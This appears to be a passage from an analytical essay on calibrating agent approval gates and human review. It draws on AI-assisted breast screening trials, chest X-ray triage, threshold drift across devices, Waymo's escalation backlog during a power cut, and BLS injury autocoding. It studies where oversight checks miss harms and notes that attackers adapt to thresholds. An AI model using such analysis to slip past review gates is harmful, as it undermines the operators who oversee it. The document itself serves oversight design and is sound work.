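Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. On these figures, most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed before the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Earlier detection can still help, since the position paper describes most of the extra cancers as small, invasive and not yet in the lymph nodes.

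*Augmentation or erosion* summarises an interim analysis of 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2 per cent for further tests with AI support and 2.0 per cent without it. The false positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. The trial can't separate the effect of triage from that of the help with detection, because the same women got both, so a programme that copied only the triage rule might find fewer cancers.

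### PRAIM: a normal tag and a safety net

German radiologists used a different arrangement in PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software with two thresholds. The software tagged examinations below the lower threshold as normal in the radiologist's worklist and activated a safety net for those above the upper one. The radiologist first read the examination without help, and if they judged it unsuspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. Examinations between the thresholds had no label. Two radiologists still read every examination.

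The developers set both thresholds on older German images, aiming to tag 60 per cent of examinations as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5 per cent. These are workload targets, with no stated limit on missed cancers. In use, the system tagged 56.7 per cent of examinations as normal and triggered the safety net for 1.5 per cent.

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. The recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never become invasive.

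Radiologists seem to have weighed the safety net's alerts on their merits, even though only about one in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. In the AI group of 260,739 women, they received 2,233 alerts, or one per 117 examinations. They changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, just under half, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. The radiologists had formed their own opinion before each alert appeared, which Eisemann and colleagues say limits automation bias.

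The normal tag may have had the opposite effect. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or one in about 7,700. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the software had also classified as normal, or one in about 4,300. At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers in the AI group instead of 20. Chance or different readers could explain the difference, but so could radiologists reading tagged examinations less thoroughly.

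Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, the number of readings would have fallen by 56.7 per cent. Recalls would have been 15.0 per cent lower than in the control group, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher.

That calculation counts only cancers found at screening. If 20 were the true total among the 154,891 tagged examinations, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate of missed cancers would be about 0.19 per 1,000, using the exact binomial method. Few agent operators have enough labelled cases to get a limit that low. But both radiologists may have missed other cancers in this group, and the follow-up that would reveal them takes two to three years.

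PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because the radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to read the examinations it had tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, which put more of the women with cancer in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the cases, and several checks gave similar results, but weighting can't correct for differences the researchers didn't measure.

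### How missed cancers supply labels

Breast screening can provide evidence about a radiologist's decision whether or not the woman is recalled. If she is, further tests usually show whether she has cancer. If she isn't, a missed cancer keeps growing and may cause symptoms or show up at the next screening, and researchers can then match the diagnosis to the earlier images. An agent's approval gate gets this kind of evidence only for actions that run, because no one can observe what a blocked deletion would have destroyed.

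Counting only the errors that people notice at the time can greatly overstate performance. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on old images from 115,973 British women and followed their records for 39 months. The original screening had found 876 of the 2,001 cancers. Another 336 appeared before the next screening, and 789 were found at that screening. The system's sensitivity was 91.3 per cent for the cancers found at the original screening, but 54.1 per cent for all 2,001. The first human reader's sensitivity for all 2,001 was 43.7 per cent.

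Some of the cancers counted in those lower figures probably developed after the screening, so the figures don't show that half the cancers were visible and overlooked. Follow-up also can't show whether a small cancer that radiologists found would ever have harmed the woman. Still, an operator who counts only the dangerous actions that reviewers reject is making the same kind of calculation that produced the 91.3 per cent figure, and has no later diagnoses to correct it.

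A system can also learn when a person should take over if it has records of both decisions and outcomes. Dvijotham and colleagues presented CoDoC in 2023, which learns from past cases whether to rely on a medical AI's score or defer to a clinician. The test was retrospective, so it could not show how clinicians would behave if they received only the deferred cases. Eisemann and colleagues cite an earlier retrospective study by Leibig and colleagues, in which software handled the cases it was confident about and referred the uncertain ones to radiologists. This combination did better than either the software or the radiologists alone, and PRAIM tested a version of it in practice.

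### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

Some developers want software to report normal chest X-rays without a human reading them, which is closer to what an agent's gate does when it lets an action run. How much work this could save depends on how many X-rays are normal and how cautious the threshold is. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, 29 per cent of the images were normal. The software could identify half of those at a threshold the researchers considered clinically acceptable, which would reduce radiologists' reporting work by 15 per cent.

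Sensitivity alone is a poor measure of a triage system's safety. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* reports a test on 522 images and cites a Danish study that tested similar software on hospital patients and others. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| | Test on 522 images | Danish study |
|---|---|---|
| Images that were normal | 88% | 28% |
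| Abnormal images caught | 97% | 99.1% |
| Normal images cleared | 76% | 28% |
| All images that would need no radiologist | 67% | 8.5% |
| Abnormal images among those | 0.6% | 7.6% |

The Danish software missed a smaller share of the abnormal images, yet about one in 13 of the images it cleared would have been abnormal, because most of the patients had something wrong. Like a gate's selective harm rate, this figure depends on what share of cases are dangerous to begin with. Not every miss would matter, since old rib fractures can count as abnormalities. The software in the smaller test missed two of only 64 abnormal images, so its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 11 per cent.

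Fully autonomous reporting also raises legal questions. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists British radiation and data-protection rules among the obstacles, along with the lack of a framework for deciding who is accountable for an error. It calls for continued monitoring after release. The same question of accountability arises when an agent acts without approval.

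### Thresholds that drift

A threshold that works at one clinic can fail at another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled published results and found an average AUROC of about 0.89 for software working alone. But the plausible range for a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96, so the review recommends validating the software locally before use.

Kelly and colleagues found that thresholds they had set on images from about 2016 failed when used in late 2023, during a trial run at 12 London sites where the software's decisions did not affect patients. The software would have recalled 11.3 and 12.3 per cent of women at the two screening services, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. The target was to stay within two percentage points of the reader. After two weeks the researchers reset the thresholds, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7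 and 10.0 per cent, against 4.7 per cent for the readers at both services. The software's rate at the second service was still well above the target.

The software's ranking of cases had hardly changed, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both old and new images. Only the threshold was wrong, and recalibration can fix that. But cancer outcomes were not yet available after two weeks, so the researchers used the recall rate instead, which shows how much work a threshold creates but not how many cancers it misses.

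A change in equipment can suddenly cause the same problem. *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance* (de Vries et al., 2023) found that a software upgrade on the X-ray machines roughly tripled the share of women that an AI system would have recalled. Recalibration then reduced that share from about 48 to 13 per cent, though the screening service itself had recalled only 5.0 per cent. With a separate threshold for each software version, the AI system would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers screening had found and 47 of the 138 with interval cancers.

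A drifting threshold can also send too few cases to people, which is harder to notice. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied one AI system to 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. They first chose the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity overall, then a separate one for each machine.

| Machine | Flagged, shared threshold | Cancers missed | Flagged, own threshold | Cancers missed |
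|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 12.9% | 4 of 62 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 8.4% | 8 of 33 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 17.2% | 2 of 20 |

The cancers in the table are those that radiologists had found at screening. With the shared threshold, a manager who tracked only workload would have thought the Philips machine was the best of the three, but the software missed more than a third of the cancers imaged on it. A separate threshold helped only partly, because the software's scores were less informative on that machine. According to the vendor, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Calibrating each group separately can't fix a score that fails to pick out the dangerous cases in one of them, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may need to be used without AI.

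A new version of the software can change the scores of individual cases even when the totals barely change. Larsen and colleagues ran two versions of Transpara on the same Norwegian images. The share of examinations with the top score rose only from 10.1 to 10.7 per cent, and the share of screen-detected cancers with that score rose from 87.1 to 93.5 per cent. Of 200 interval cancers, 90 had the top score with the old version and 89 with the new one, but 23 had moved up to that score and 24 had moved down from it. The newer version was better overall, but under MASAI's rule some women with cancer would have lost their second reader. An operator who updates an agent's risk model therefore has to score the whole calibration set again.

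### Waymo's cars in a power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis can ask people for help during a ride. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that a team called "fleet response" answers the driving software's questions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software treats a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes asks the team for a confirmation check before making its choice.

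On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation spiked, creating a backlog. Slow answers added to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets. The company paused service in the area, directed its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

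Waymo's account omits the number of requests, the waiting times, the number of staff and how the software decides when to ask. If one crossing in ten had prompted a question, 7,000 crossings would have produced 700 questions in a day on top of the usual ones. A team that is normally busy half the time falls behind once requests more than double.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Each car stopped and asked when unsure, which is roughly what an escalation policy is supposed to make it do. The problem was that one cause made a large part of the fleet ask at the same time. Neither a bound on each car's error rate nor an average escalation rate from ordinary days would have revealed this risk.

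Waiting for an answer also caused problems. A car that stops in a junction blocks other traffic, including other Waymo cars. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database can similarly disrupt other agents that depend on it.

Many agents could likewise escalate at once after a faulty model update or a cloud provider failure, leaving too few reviewers for the requests. Staffing for the average day isn't enough to handle such a surge, but the operator can prepare by letting reviewers decide many identical requests at once and by choosing in advance which tasks to pause.

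Waymo chose to have its cars ask staff fewer questions. It described the confirmation checks as a precaution from its early deployment and said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so they could cross more decisively. This reduces the staff's workload but leaves more decisions to the software in unusual conditions. If 7,000 independent crossings had all been harmless, they would support an upper limit of about one harmful crossing in 2,300. But people had confirmed some of those crossings, so the record is weaker evidence of how safe the cars would be without asking.

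### Automatic coding of injury reports

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has used a confidence threshold since 2014, in work where mistakes do little damage. Its yearly survey collects more than 200,000 descriptions of workplace injuries and illnesses, according to *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024). In a typical description, a sanitation worker slipped on a wet floor and broke an arm. Each description needs separate codes for details such as occupation, nature of the injury, body part and event. The software assigns a code if its estimated probability exceeds the threshold, and staff assign the rest.

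To choose the threshold, BLS first needed reliable labels. Three experts in different regions independently coded each of 1,000 past cases, and national specialists settled the disagreements (Measure, 2017, *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*). For every possible threshold, BLS then combined the software's codes above it with the original staff codes below it, and compared the result with the experts' codes. It kept the threshold that gave the best overall quality (Measure, *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*).

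This method accounts for human error, which most tests of calibrated gates ignore. Staff had assigned the right event code in 52.4 per cent of the 1,000 cases, while a neural network got 69.8 per cent right. For the nature of the injury, staff were right in 80.4 per cent of cases and the network in 91.1 per cent. Sending more cases to people would therefore often have made the statistics less accurate. The experts agreed with one another only 70.4 per cent of the time before the specialists intervened.

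The method has no guaranteed bound. It doesn't account for sampling error or the number of thresholds tried, and an accuracy of about 60 per cent measured on 1,000 cases is uncertain by three percentage points either way. As a precaution, BLS instead started by having the software assign about a quarter of the occupation codes, kept people involved, and held back a sample of cases to reassess the software continually. The next table, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, shows how the software's share grew.

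| Survey year | Occupation | Nature of injury | Part of body | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 14% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 81% |

BLS does not explain the 2020 drop in the software's share, which affected every kind of code. A change of classification probably caused the 2023 drop. According to its *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC*, BLS adopted a new classification for injuries that year but kept its existing one for occupations. The software's share fell for every kind of injury code and rose for occupations. For the nature of the injury, the share left to staff grew from 5 to 28 per cent, or from roughly 10,000 descriptions to 56,000 if the survey collected 200,000.

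As in San Francisco, a change in conditions sent people several times as much work, but BLS had anticipated this one. Measure had warned in 2017 that new classifications might force a return to manual coding until staff had labelled enough new cases. Injury reports could also wait without blocking a road. Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019) reported that the software had earlier freed staff to contact companies and check results, so BLS still had experienced coders to call on.

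### What an agent's operator can copy

An agent that sorts support tickets or fills in standard records works under conditions much like those at BLS. The cases repeat, experts can agree on most answers, and someone can correct a mistake later. Its operator can compare software and staff on the same labelled cases and hold back a random sample for checking. This works less well for a general coding agent because its tools and models change so often. But mammography shows that even a narrow task needs its threshold checked after each equipment change.

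Agent operators can partly adopt the follow-up used in cancer screening. They can inspect a sample of executed actions a month later, whether or not a person approved them, and look for lost data, leaked secrets or complaints. Blocked actions can't be checked this way because they have no later outcome. In screening, an interval cancer, which is diagnosed after a negative result and before the next screening, can reveal that the first reading was wrong.

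Radiologists, like people who review an agent's actions, look for something rare. Screening finds about six cancers per 1,000 women. But reading images is their job, they are trained for it, and a second reader or a conference of colleagues often checks their decision. A developer who approves commands between other tasks has none of these advantages. An operator could hire dedicated reviewers for high-risk actions. It could also follow PRAIM's order of work and show the risk model's warning only after the reviewer has made a first decision.

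A randomised trial like MASAI would let a company test the gate and its reviewers together, but it would need many harmful events. MASAI had about 175 interval cancers and could rule out a 20 per cent increase only because the AI group did somewhat better. With equal rates in the two groups, it would have needed about 460. If one agent task in 10,000 causes serious harm, observing 460 harmful events would mean following 4.6 million tasks. The result would apply only to ordinary accidents, because attackers, unlike tumours and injury reports, adapt to a threshold.
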